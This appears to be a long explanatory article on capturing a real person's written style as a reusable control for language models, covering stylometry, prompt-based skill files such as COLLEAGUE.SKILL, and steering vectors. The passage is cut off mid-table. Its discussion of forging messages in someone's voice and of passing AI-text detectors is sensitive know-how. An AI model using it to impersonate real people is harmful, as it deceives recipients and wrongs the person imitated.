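# Extracting a real person's written voice into a reusable control for a language model

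## What a written voice is, and what it means to store one for reuse

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Most people encounter these models as chat assistants, which write in much the same way for everyone. With some extra work, a model can write like one particular person. Persona capture uses a collection of that person's ordinary writing, such as emails, posts, columns and books, to create a file that makes the model write in their style on any subject. The collection is called a personal corpus, and the file is called a reusable control.

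Some people want a control built from their own writing so they can answer more email than they could alone. Some companies want to keep the working habits of an employee who is leaving. Someone could also use the same control to send a message under another person's name.

### Written voice

A person's written voice consists of the recurring choices of wording, rhythm, structure and stance (how sure, warm or ironic the writer sounds) by which readers recognise that person's writing. The speaking voice is a separate matter, with its own cloning methods. In *Voice in Digital Discourse*, the applied linguist Paul Kei Matsuda (2011) defines voice more briefly as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". Matsuda compares this to a comedian's impression of a politician, which reproduces only a consistent combination of features that sets the politician apart from other people.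 A copy can therefore be convincing even if it leaves out most of what the person does.

Recognition also depends on who is reading. *Identity in Written Discourse* (Matsuda, 2015) describes a study of blind peer review in which reviewers formed a picture of the anonymous author from whichever features stood out as they read, not from a fixed list. Two readers may therefore recognize the same writer by different features, so an imitation might convince only one of them.

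These choices are often small. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of research on telling authors apart, gives two sentences that mean nearly the same thing: "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". A given writer will tend to use one kind of sentence rather than the other. Much of the evidence in that field concerns function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". *The Science of Why AI Still Can't Write Like You* (Moretti, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which two researchers in the 1960s identified Alexander Hamilton's contributions to *The Federalist Papers* largely by the word "upon".

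These habits can be strong enough to tell writers apart. In one controlled experiment that Wang reports, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics, across three genres. Counts of 60 function words identified which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, the figure was 88.1%. In another study, 18 writers summarised the same source text twice, thirty days apart, and each used at least one string of seven to nine characters in both summaries that appeared nowhere else in the data. The researchers still attributed individuality to the combination of many ordinary constructions rather than to signature phrases. In a much larger test, a program given three posts ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 in a fifth of cases, though bloggers' favourite subjects probably helped.

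Linguists call a person's own version of a language an idiolect, but they disagree about whether idiolects exist. According to one position in Wang's survey, people learn language by moving towards their community's pattern, until the remaining individual differences are too small to matter. According to another, an idiolect is a series of grammars, one for each period of a life, so a linguistic "fingerprint" only makes sense within a limited stretch of time. Persona capture doesn't require settling this, since it needs only habits that recur in the corpus. But the age of the texts matters, because a control made from old ones reproduces how the person wrote then. When researchers tested six nineteenth-century French novelists against their own earlier books, the average probability that the software gave to common authorship fell from 0.949 for books a year or less apart to 0.811 for books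 fifteen years apart.

### Four things that are easy to mistake for it

**The style of a genre** is the manner shared by texts of one kind, such as newspaper columns or status updates to a manager. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) treats genre as the baseline for judging an individual's choices. *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (Grieve, 2023) shows how much two writers can differ within a genre. It compares 130 opinion columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two British conservatives of similar age and education who wrote for the same newspaper in the same years. A statistical analysis of 66 grammatical features produced a single scale on which 96.2% of Hague's columns fell on one side and 94.6% of Moore's on the other. Moore tells stories, using past tenses, "he" and "she", and verbs of saying, while Hague argues, using abstract nouns, long noun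 phrases and frequent "will" and "would". A model that had learned only the general style of conservative newspaper columns would not sound like either of them.

Grieve draws a stronger conclusion from this, that writers differ mainly in register (the way language shifts with situation and purpose) and much less in anything like a private dialect. Two columnists are weak evidence for a general theory, and Wang leaves the matter open. If Grieve is right, though, a control made from columns stores how someone writes columns, and may be a poor guide to how the same person would write a letter of condolence. An experiment with 21 students, who each wrote in six genres on six topics, gives this worry some support. Software identified the right student 94% of the time on a new topic and 82% of the time in a new genre.

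In AI research, a **persona** usually means a character that a model can play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a trained model as something like an author with a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional ones and the helpful assistant that users talk to. A user can ask for a gruff sea captain without supplying anything a real captain wrote. Anthropic has likewise produced controls for traits such as sycophancy from only a definition of the trait. Persona capture is narrower because it starts from one real person's own texts.

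**Knowledge and opinions.** *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for simulations of individuals, separates what people say (opinions, memories and reasoning) from how they say it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). A simulation can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), richer data about a person improved what the generated narratives conveyed about that person, but not the individual style of the writing. The two are much harder to separate in a corpus, because people write in their own manner about their own subjects. If a columnist has written about railways for years, a careless copy of their voice will reproduce the subject along with the style.

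**Legal identity**, as the United Nations defines it, consists of basic characteristics that registration confers, such as name, sex, and place and date of birth. No authority registers a written voice. A person can write in their own voice under a pseudonym, and their name can appear on a text that someone else wrote.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. The model has 36 layers, and each token's list is 2,560 numbers long.

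The numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations. A layer does not replace the list that reaches it. It computes a change and adds the change on, so that for layer *l*

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

where *x* is the list and *f* is whatever the layer computes from it. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, attaches it to the text and begins again. Since the layers themselves work by addition, someone who runs the model on their own machine can add a further list of numbers partway up, and every later layer will take the altered total as its input.

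The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and Qwen3-4B has about four billion of them. They stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with every token. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning changes them again by training the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. A prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, including any instructions and pasted samples. It acts only through the activations and doesn't change the weights.

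Another tool is the text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole passage and usually comes from a separate model. Passages that are alike in some respect get lists that are close together, and the model's training determines which respect. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) uses embeddings trained to place texts by the same author near each other whatever the topic, though in practice topic still has some effect.

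### What makes a control reusable

A reusable control is a stored object that makes a model write like a particular person whenever it is applied. Its holder can keep it separately from the corpus, apply it to any new request, and share it with others.

A control stored separately from the corpus still works after someone deletes the 5,000 emails it was made from. The degree of separation depends on the kind of control. A document of instructions may quote the person's sentences, whereas a list of 2,560 numbers contains nothing a reader could recognise as anyone's email.

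A control works on any new request, and *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) puts this property at the centre of a wider concept. It describes a "mimetic model" as one that simulates a specific individual in new situations, whether in prose or at chess, and is therefore "broader than any one of its outputs". It also distinguishes four parties who matter to questions of harm and consent. The target is the person being simulated, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with its output. One person can have several of these roles, as when someone builds a model of their own email style.

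People already share these controls publicly. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that turns chat logs, email and work documents into a package of text files, which users can install in several AI agents. Its public gallery listed 215 packages from 165 contributors on 28 May 2026. Zhou and colleagues note that these counts measure distribution, not quality, and they do not claim that the packages reproduce anyone faithfully. They also warn that persona systems often fail by mixing factual knowledge, practical judgment and surface tone. Their packages keep working methods and manner of expression in separate files, so a user can load either without the other.

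In some cases, saving is all that separates a control from a one-off imitation. Someone who pastes three old emails into a chat window and asks for a fourth has made an imitation, and the prompt becomes a control only if they save it for next time. Popp and colleagues trained a network that takes three sample texts and outputs a list of numbers for steering a model towards their author, without needing to store anything for each author. The network is a general tool for making controls, and its output becomes a control for one person when someone saves it.

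A single imitation produces one text, and making another means doing the work again. A ghostwriter is closer to a reusable control, since a good one can write in a client's manner for years and on any subject. But nobody can copy the ghostwriter's skill, and the ghostwriter can turn down a job or ask whether the client really means it. The client has also normally hired the ghostwriter, whereas the target of a control may not know that it exists. Parody exaggerates a few features so that readers notice the imitation, and the joke is lost on anyone who takes it for the real thing. A control has no such signal built in, so the same file can produce a parody or a letter that its recipient believes, depending on what the operator asks for.

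A control can sit in the prompt, the activations or the weights. A prompt control is typically a skill file, a text document of instructions and examples that an AI agent loads to take on a task or manner. An activation control is a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the residual stream while the model writes. A weight control is usually a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model that users can store and swap.

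### A columnist and an office worker

The running examples are two invented people: a newspaper columnist with 300 published columns and an office worker who has written 5,000 private emails and chat messages.

The columnist's corpus is large and uniform. At the typical lengths Grieve found for Hague and Moore, 300 columns come to between 330,000 and 370,000 words, all edited and in one genre. The office worker's corpus might come to 200,000 words if messages average 40 words, but it mixes apologies, jokes, status reports and one-line replies to very different people. When the linguist Bernard Bloch introduced the term idiolect in 1948, he limited it to one speaker dealing with one other person at one time, to keep different styles of speaking apart. By that definition, the office worker's messages contain dozens of idiolects.

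They are also short. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) found individual style to be consistent in social media texts of as few as 100 tokens, which is still longer than many office messages. On a German benchmark in Wang's survey, the score for deciding whether two texts share an author rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1, the maximum, at 900. This gives someone making a control an advantage, because they can pool thousands of messages, while someone checking a suspicious message may have only that one.

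The two cases also differ in fame. The columnist's work is probably already in the pre-training text of large models, so prompting with the columnist's name may reproduce some of the voice without any control. Models are unlikely to have been trained on the office worker's writing.

The texts also differ in who holds them. Anyone can gather the columns, as Grieve did from a commercial news database. The office worker's messages are held by the employer, the companies that run the mail and chat services, and the people who received them. An employee who leaves may lose access to the messages the employer keeps. Zhou and colleagues built their system with departing colleagues in mind, and it can import from Slack and email archives.

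A forged column would have to appear in public, where the columnist, an editor and thousands of regular readers could compare it with 300 genuine ones. A forged office message goes to one person in a private thread. That person may know the office worker's habits better than any newspaper reader knows the columnist's, and may spot a wrong greeting at once. If they don't notice the forgery, probably nobody else will, and the office worker may never learn that the message existed.

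## Capturing a voice in a prompt or skill file

A prompt is the simplest kind of control. It requires no access to the model's weights or activations, so it works with any commercial chat assistant. It can include the writer's name, samples of their work, or a description of their habits, and many skill files combine all three.

### Names, samples and descriptions

Naming a writer is enough only if the model already knows their work, because the name calls up patterns stored in the weights. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for poems in the style of Walt Whitman or William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump or Barack Obama. They supplied a topic but no samples or hints about diction, to see what the models had absorbed in training. The model has probably learned nothing about the office worker's writing,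 so it can only guess from what the name suggests or write in its usual manner. Even for the columnist, the result depends on which columns the model absorbed, so it may change when the operator switches models.

Writing samples can let a model imitate an author who isn't famous enough to imitate by name alone. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few examples of the wanted output, followed by a request for another, and the model picks up the pattern from the examples. *PersonalBench* (2026), a test of personalised writing, uses five randomly chosen posts and an instruction to match their sentence structure, tone, vocabulary and punctuation. Nobody has to work out what makes the author distinctive, but the model has to process the samples again for every new text.

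A description of the person's writing habits can replace the samples. *PersonalBench* has a model read the samples in the role of a forensic linguist and write a detailed profile that includes quoted phrases. A new request then contains only the profile and a topic. People can read and edit a profile, unlike a steering vector, but it only helps if it describes the right habits.

### How well samples work

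In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot prompting on 400 everyday authors: 150 writers of Enron emails, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. They split each person's texts into two halves and had GPT-4.1 summarise every text in one half, about 40,000 in all. A model then received a summary and five random texts from the other half of that author's work, and wrote the summarised piece as the author might have, so the researchers could compare each imitation with the original. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) each produced more than 40,000 texts. Four of them also worked from the summaries alone.

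The researchers scored the imitations in four ways:

- **Verification:** a program judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author.
- **Attribution:** a program ranked all the authors in that genre, and the imitation passed if the right one came in the top five.
- **Style matching:** a statistical model measured how far the text's linguistic features lay from the author's usual ones.
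- **AI detection:** GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, estimated whether a person or a machine had written the text.

On genuine texts, the verification program was right 88% to 91% of the time, and GPTZero accepted at least 99% as human.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the better imitators. Its scores, in per cent, rose as follows when it received five samples instead of none:

| Genre | Verification | Attribution | Attribution of genuine texts | Judged human |
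|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9 → 97.4 | 87.7 → 92.2 | 94.9 | 0.4 → 20.5 |
| Email | 86.0 → 96.4 | 28.9 → 59.6 | 79.8 | 1.9 → 54.3 |
| Forum posts | 53.3 → 65.9 | 19.1 → 35.6 | 89.7 | 1.2 → 20.8 |
| Blogs | 10.4 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 44.3 | 95.5 | 0.8 → 18.7 |

Genre affected verification scores more than the choice of model did. When given writing samples, all six models scored between 94% and 98% for news and between 16% and 22% for blogs. GPTZero's results varied much more between models, and it classed almost none of GPT-4o's news articles as human-written. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is especially good at recognising text from GPT models.

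The researchers conclude that models can approximate personal style in news and email but struggle with informal writing. The news result is weak evidence for this, because models that had seen nothing by the journalist still passed verification about 94% of the time, and adding samples raised that by only two to four points. The verification program was probably responding to the subject and the general style of news reports. Mistaking a match in topic for a match in style is called the content confound. The email attribution score is better evidence, because the samples doubled it.

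Scores barely changed when the number of samples rose from two to ten. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text gave worse results. In a smaller follow-up with three models, it cut attribution for email from 69% to 36%, perhaps because a narrow selection shows less of the author's range. Choosing samples of similar length raised the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human from 11% to 52%, but fewer of those posts matched the author's usual features. The study used no human judges and didn't test whether a model could write in a genre that the samples didn't cover.

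Gupta and Ishihara (2026) ran a similar test in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using models available in January 2026. They gave each model three product reviews by one Amazon customer, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its authorship embedding was close enough to those of the samples. The cut-off was the distance that best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The researchers had made the task easier than usual by picking the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144.

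Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, compared with 58 among the customers' own reviews. It also copied sentences with small changes, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". A longer prompt with detailed style guidance and a warning against copying raised its success rate from 29% to 36% but barely reduced the copying. Most of the other models reused phrases too little, less than real people reuse their own.

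Gupta and Ishihara's models had to write on new topics without a summary of a real text, and most of the apparent success disappeared. That fits the suspicion that subject matter inflated the earlier news scores. The two studies use different measures, though, so the lower scores don't show that models have got worse at imitating writers. Gupta and Ishihara also found that writers were easier to imitate when their own samples resembled one another, while having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The columnist should therefore be easier to imitate than the office worker, whose messages vary much more.

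Prompting has also fallen short in other tests. In *IMPersona* (2025), judges who knew the person being imitated mistook the best prompted model for that person 25% of the time, compared with 44% for a fine-tuned model with a memory system. Prompted imitations have also failed to fool forensic software (Zeng and Nini, 2026, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*).

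### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

Anthropic introduced skill files in late 2025 so that its Claude models could load instructions for specialised tasks, and other AI companies adopted the format. Its use for capturing people came about almost by accident. On 30 March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project offered to turn a departed colleague's messages and documents into a skill, which it described as a way to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills". Zhou called it a whim that took less than four hours to build, according to the *South China Morning Post* (2026).

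The colleague.skill project spread through China as a joke about job insecurity. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that it collected more than 6,600 stars (GitHub's version of a like) in five days. People soon made "ex.skill" and "boss.skill", and others built a skill imitating Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known education adviser who had died that March. Some companies were already requiring employees to package their work as skills. Caixin Global (2026) describes colleague.skill as the point when the wider trend of workers training their AI replacements took clear shape.

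By late May the project had about 18,500 stars, and Zhou and colleagues had written their paper on a much more developed version. A user supplies a short profile of the person along with the source material, which the system analyses in two passes. One extracts the person's procedures, standards, rules of thumb and other working methods into a capability track. The other extracts how the person expresses themselves and deals with people into a behaviour track. Users can edit the file for each track, and the system combines the two in a main skill file. An agent sees only a short description of the skill until someone invokes the skill, and then loads the full instructions.

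Users can correct the result in ordinary language. If a user says "he would not say that", the system records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. Corrections about working methods change the relevant part of the capability file. The system archives the current version before each change so the user can restore it. It has separate settings for colleagues, public figures and personal relationships. The public-figure setting favours first-hand writing and long interviews, and checks for missing sources and unstated limitations.

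The paper doesn't test how closely a skill resembles the person it came from. Zhou and colleagues leave that to future studies, and suggest checking whether the skill catches the same problems in a piece of work as the person would. The only evidence outside the paper is people's impressions. Developers of several Zhang Xuefeng imitations put the resemblance at 50% to 60%. A gaming media company in Shandong cloned a former employee with his consent. A source there said in China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that the clone handled routine questions and spreadsheets but was not as smart as the real person.

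The project also prompted an "anti-distillation" response. The open-source tool Anti-Distill removes valuable personal knowledge from skill files that employees write themselves, but *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that it can't protect emails and chats that an employer already holds. Workers' rights over such records are a matter of consent.

### A written voice or a caricature of one

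Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, did test skill files, including some made by a process adapted from COLLEAGUE.SKILL. They used 7,500 messages from 50 simulated people, and had a model judge how much of each person's profile survived in the file. Communication style survived best, at 86% to 92% across three models and three ways of making the file. They then measured how many of the person's characteristic words and phrases appeared when an agent used the file:

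$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{skill}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{profile}} - r_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *r* is the share of those expressions that appeared in the agent's text, calculated separately for when the agent had the skill file, no information about the person, and the person's full profile. A gain of 100% means the skill file worked as well as the full profile.

With GPT 5.4, a file written in one step from the messages kept 92% of the communication traits and gave a gain of 87% for communication style. The COLLEAGUE.SKILL-style file kept 88% of the traits, but its gain was 42%. This is probably because the COLLEAGUE.SKILL process turns a person's phrasing into statements about character, which can describe their manner correctly without giving the model the words to reproduce it. This may not hold for other models, since the same process had the strongest overall effect on Gemini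 3.6 Flash.

The simulated people also make the task easier because a model wrote their messages from a list of traits, so a good description could recover nearly everything that made them distinctive. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) compares profiles of real people, who don't write from a list, with texts they wrote that the profiling model had not seen. A music reviewer's profile predicted the sign-off word for word, as well as a favourite metaphor. It also listed a fractional star rating as a fingerprint, but the reviewer left the rating out. Another profile included a warning against the first person, but the author wrote "we propose".

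A profile becomes a caricature when it records a tendency and the model treats it as a rule. *PersonalBench*'s prompt even tells the model to follow every detail. An imitation of the music reviewer would then always include the star rating, though the real reviewer sometimes forgets it or doesn't bother.

*Who are you?* (2026) tested whether people could identify a particular person by questioning an unseen writer. One of the writers was a system built from that person's messages by prompting, without fine-tuning. Its exaggerated style made it detectable, but questioners still picked it more often than human impersonators, though less often than the real person. Most groups relied on only four of twelve possible signals, all of which a skill file can describe: word choice, small habits of spelling and punctuation, and how conscientious and how outgoing the writer seemed. The ranking is tentative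 because the experiment had one target and at most 20 rounds per comparison, but it suggests that an exaggerated imitation can still pass for the real person.

A readable file tends to miss the less noticeable parts of a style. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, generated texts from known style instructions and asked an eight-billion-parameter model to describe their style. Its descriptions matched the real instructions less closely than randomly drawn instructions did. Larger models may do better, and the random instructions were helped by sharing the real ones' format. Kim and Jurgens also trained a system to turn a style embedding into written instructions, which brought a model's output closer to human authors' writing than ordinary prompting methods did. Written instructions can therefore capture more of a style than a model finds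 when simply asked to describe a text. Still, it is hard to see how a usable instruction could convey the exact balance of "the", "of" and "but" that helps software tell writers apart.

Even accurate observations may not make a good control. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), two annotators checked 91 claims in skill files made from programmers' past interactions with coding agents. They found about 87% at least weakly supported, but the researchers caution that this accuracy does not necessarily improve results on new tasks.

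Corrections can fix some errors, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they can also build in the editor's bias. Each correction reflects what a particular user noticed or remembered. A manager who remembers the office worker mainly for being sarcastic may keep correcting the file until it produces text more sarcastic than the office worker's own.

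## Capturing a voice as a direction in the model's activations

A skill file can hold only what someone has put into words. A steering vector, which software adds to a model's activations, doesn't require a written description of the voice. Researchers calculate it by comparing the activations produced by a person's texts with those produced by plain versions of the same texts. The columnist's overuse of "of" can therefore affect the vector even if nobody has noticed the habit.

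### How contrastive extraction works

Researchers call the usual method contrastive extraction. It starts with a text by the author, such as a column. A language model writes a neutral text with the same content, and software runs both texts through the model that will do the imitating and records the activations at a chosen layer. Each text produces one list of numbers per token, so researchers either average these lists or keep only the last one. Subtracting the neutral text's list from the author's leaves a list of differences. The software does the same for more of the author's texts and averages the results:

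$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(y_i^{+}) - h(y_i^{-})\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is a text by the author, *y*⁻ is its neutral counterpart, *h* is the list recorded for a text, and *n* is the number of pairs. The result, *s*, is the steering vector. When the model writes something new, the software changes the activations at that layer for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha s$$

The vector points from neutral writing towards the author's, and the strength α sets how far the software shifts the model's activations in that direction. A negative α shifts them away from the author's style.

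Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first reflects how chatty a text is, the second how much it is about railways, and the third nothing in particular. The columnist has written two columns about railways:

| | Columnist's version | Neutral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | (5, 7, 1) | (3, 7, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |
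| Column 2 | (4, 7, 3) | (0, 7, 2) | (4, 0, 1) |
| Average | | | (3, 0, 0) |

Both versions of each column are about railways, so the second number cancels out. The differences in the third are random and average to zero, which leaves only the chattiness. If the model is now writing about gardening and its activations are (1, 1, 2), adding the direction at a strength of 0.5 changes them to (2.5, 1, 2), which makes the text chattier but keeps it about gardening.

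If the neutral texts had been about cookery, with a 1 as their second number, the average difference would have been (3, 6, 0). Adding this difference at the same strength would then give (2.5, 4, 2), and trains would start to appear in the gardening column. This is the content confound again, which the method tries to avoid by matching the content. In a real model, chattiness and railways would each be spread over many numbers, but the subtraction works the same way.

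If α is too large, the model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, because the later layers receive input unlike anything they were trained on. For example, a strength of 10 would turn (1, 1, 2) into (31, 1, 2), and the first number would be far larger than anything ordinary text produces.

The finished control takes up about 15 kilobytes, while the columnist's 300 columns would fill roughly 2 megabytes as plain text. Qwen3-4B uses 2,560 numbers per token at each layer, so vectors for three layers contain 7,680 numbers, stored at two bytes each. The control stays the same size however many texts are used to make it.

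### Early style vectors

The first style vectors captured moods and period styles rather than individuals. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues compared two earlier ways of making vectors in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024). One trains a vector until it makes the model produce a particular sentence. The other records activations for contrasting text and subtracts one set from the other, as an earlier experiment did with the words "love" and "hate". They applied both methods to positive and negative restaurant reviews, six emotions, and Shakespearean and modern English. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and steered it at layers 18 to 20.

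Recording activations steered the model better than training vectors did, and took at most eight hours per dataset rather than 100 to 150. The later systems described below all record activations.

Both problems from the toy example also appeared in the experiments. Konen and colleagues subtracted the average for all other styles from the average for the target style, without pairing texts by content. When they steered the model with positive restaurant reviews and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. The negative texts were restaurant reviews too, so much of the subject should have cancelled out, but satisfied customers may write more about the food. When they steered too strongly towards sadness, a character description broke down into "sadly sadly sadly".

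The right strength varied with the style and the request. The published Shakespearean example used twice the strength of the modern one, perhaps because the model's usual English is already modern. Steering made almost no difference to answers to factual questions, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*, since such answers leave little room for style.

### One vector per person

In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a vector for each user. Their system, StyleVector, pairs each of a user's past texts with a neutral version that GPT-3.5 writes in answer to the same request, such as writing a headline for an article. It then computes a vector from Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of each version and adds that vector at a single layer.

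The researchers tried three ways of turning the recordings into a vector:

- **Mean difference** averages the differences, as in the formula above.
- **Logistic regression** finds the boundary that best separates the user's texts from the neutral ones, and uses the direction that crosses it most directly.
- **Principal component analysis** finds the direction along which the differences are largest.

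All three improved the output. Zhang and colleagues used the mean difference for their main tests because it was simple and worked well. Steering worked best from about the middle of the model onwards.

The tests came from LaMP and LongLaMP, two public collections of writing tasks with examples of each user's earlier work. They covered tweets, news headlines, titles and abstracts of academic papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. The average number of past texts per user ranged from 18 for tweets to 287 for headlines. The researchers left out the email tasks because they couldn't get the private data, so the results provide little evidence about someone like the office worker.

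StyleVector's reported gain over the same model without personalisation was 8%. This is a relative gain, averaged over six tasks, in two scores that measure how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote. The gain ranged from 0.2% on one score for abstracts to 25.8% on one score for paper titles.

Four other baselines were personalised. Two retrieved the user's two most relevant past texts and put them in the prompt. The other two trained a LoRA adapter for each user, one to reproduce the user's texts and the other to prefer them to the neutral versions. StyleVector's average lead over the best alternative on each score was about 7%. But the alternatives were weak, and several did worse than the model with no personalisation.

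The storage saving is easier to interpret. A user's adapter took up 17 megabytes and the vector about 0.01, the 1,700-fold difference the paper reports. The vector was also 10 to 83 times smaller than the stored texts needed for searching, which took up 0.1 to 0.83 megabytes.

A vector can pick up the structure and punctuation of a user's headlines. One user often wrote a phrase, a colon and then advice, as in "Tips for". For an article about teenagers online, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", while the user's own headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks and recalculated the vector, the model's new headline also ended in an exclamation mark.

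### How much of the vector belongs to the person

A vector can improve the output without containing much about the individual. GPT-3.5 wrote StyleVector's neutral texts, so the subtraction also captures whatever separates human writing in general from GPT-3.5's. The neutral texts match the content of the user's texts only loosely, because GPT-3.5 answered the same requests without seeing what the user wrote. Two Reddit posts written from the same short summary can make quite different points, so some of the user's favourite subjects may remain in the vector.

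Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the activations to tell a user's texts from the neutral ones, but it would have succeeded even if it had only learned to tell human writing from GPT-3.5's. They also found clusters of users with similar vectors. In one cluster, users began headlines with a number and ended them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)", which looks more like a website's house style than a personal habit.

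Translated novels offer a cleaner test, because two people have already written the same content. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used seven novels that two professional translators had each put into English. They trained classifiers to tell apart the two translators and machine translation, which the classifiers did with an average accuracy of 86%. They then tried to make three small open models translate like one translator or the other, using 20 examples. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the intended translator:

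| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Steering by selected features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The method in the last row uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The researchers selected the 40 features that best distinguished the translator's versions from machine translation, and moved them towards their usual values for that translator.

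Steering and prompting both helped, and neither was clearly better. Neither made the classifier close to confident that the intended translator had written the text. Steering ran faster because the model didn't have to process 20 examples for every new passage. The two methods may work in a similar way, because a classifier that Scalena and colleagues trained only on activations from prompting could predict from the steered activations where steering would succeed.

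All these versions used machine translation as the contrast. An earlier version of the study, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), also tried the other human translator as the contrast, which should remove whatever the two translators have in common. For feature steering, this made no difference on the smallest model and raised the probability by 0.02 on the other two. A better contrast may help, but the gain here was small. A test described in the next section gives stronger reason for doubt, because vectors unrelated to the target author worked equally well.

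### Splitting a style into aspects

A single vector also blends every aspect of a style. Tran and colleagues tried to separate them with their system, A3S. The model rewrites a sample of the person's writing so that one aspect becomes its opposite, instead of writing one neutral text. For example, it makes a funny text serious or moves a first-person account into the third person. They defined seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax, and surface features such as capitals and emojis. They used four rewrites per aspect to get a vector for each.

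Changing only one aspect of a text proved difficult. In a check by GPT-4.1, the intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of vocabulary rewrites but in only 25.5% of structure rewrites. Reorganising a text usually alters its sentences and wording as well.

The resulting vectors all pointed in broadly the same direction. Tran and colleagues interpret this shared component as the author's overall style, but acknowledge that some of it may come from the model that wrote the rewrites. After they removed it, the remainders for 60% of the pairs of aspects pointed in partly opposite directions. The remainders averaged 63% of each vector's length. On their own they steered the model away from the author, but adding them to the shared component matched the author better than using the shared component alone.

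Plain averaging would cancel out some of the conflicting parts. A3S therefore merges the aspect vectors with weights:

$$s = \sum_{k} (R_k + A_k) \odot s_k$$

Here *s*ₖ is the vector for aspect *k*, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *R*ₖ gives more weight to entries that are large in this aspect compared with the other aspects. *A*ₖ gives more weight to the whole aspect if it agrees with the others.

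In development tests on Reddit posts, weighted merging scored 0.485 on a measure of stylistic similarity, and plain averaging scored 0.442. But the vector for figurative language alone scored 0.463, so combining aspects added little to the best single one. Using all seven aspects lowered the score to 0.388. The main tests used only figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. They left out vocabulary, syntax and surface features, which are closest to the small habits that software uses to tell real authors apart. A3S may be better at matching a text's general impression than at reproducing those habits.

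A3S also chooses a new strength for each text. It raises α in small steps until the output starts to repeat itself or fails to end properly, then backs off and refines the value. The researchers compared this with fixed strengths:

| Strength α | Style score 1 | Style score 2 | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.247 | 0.761 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.600 |
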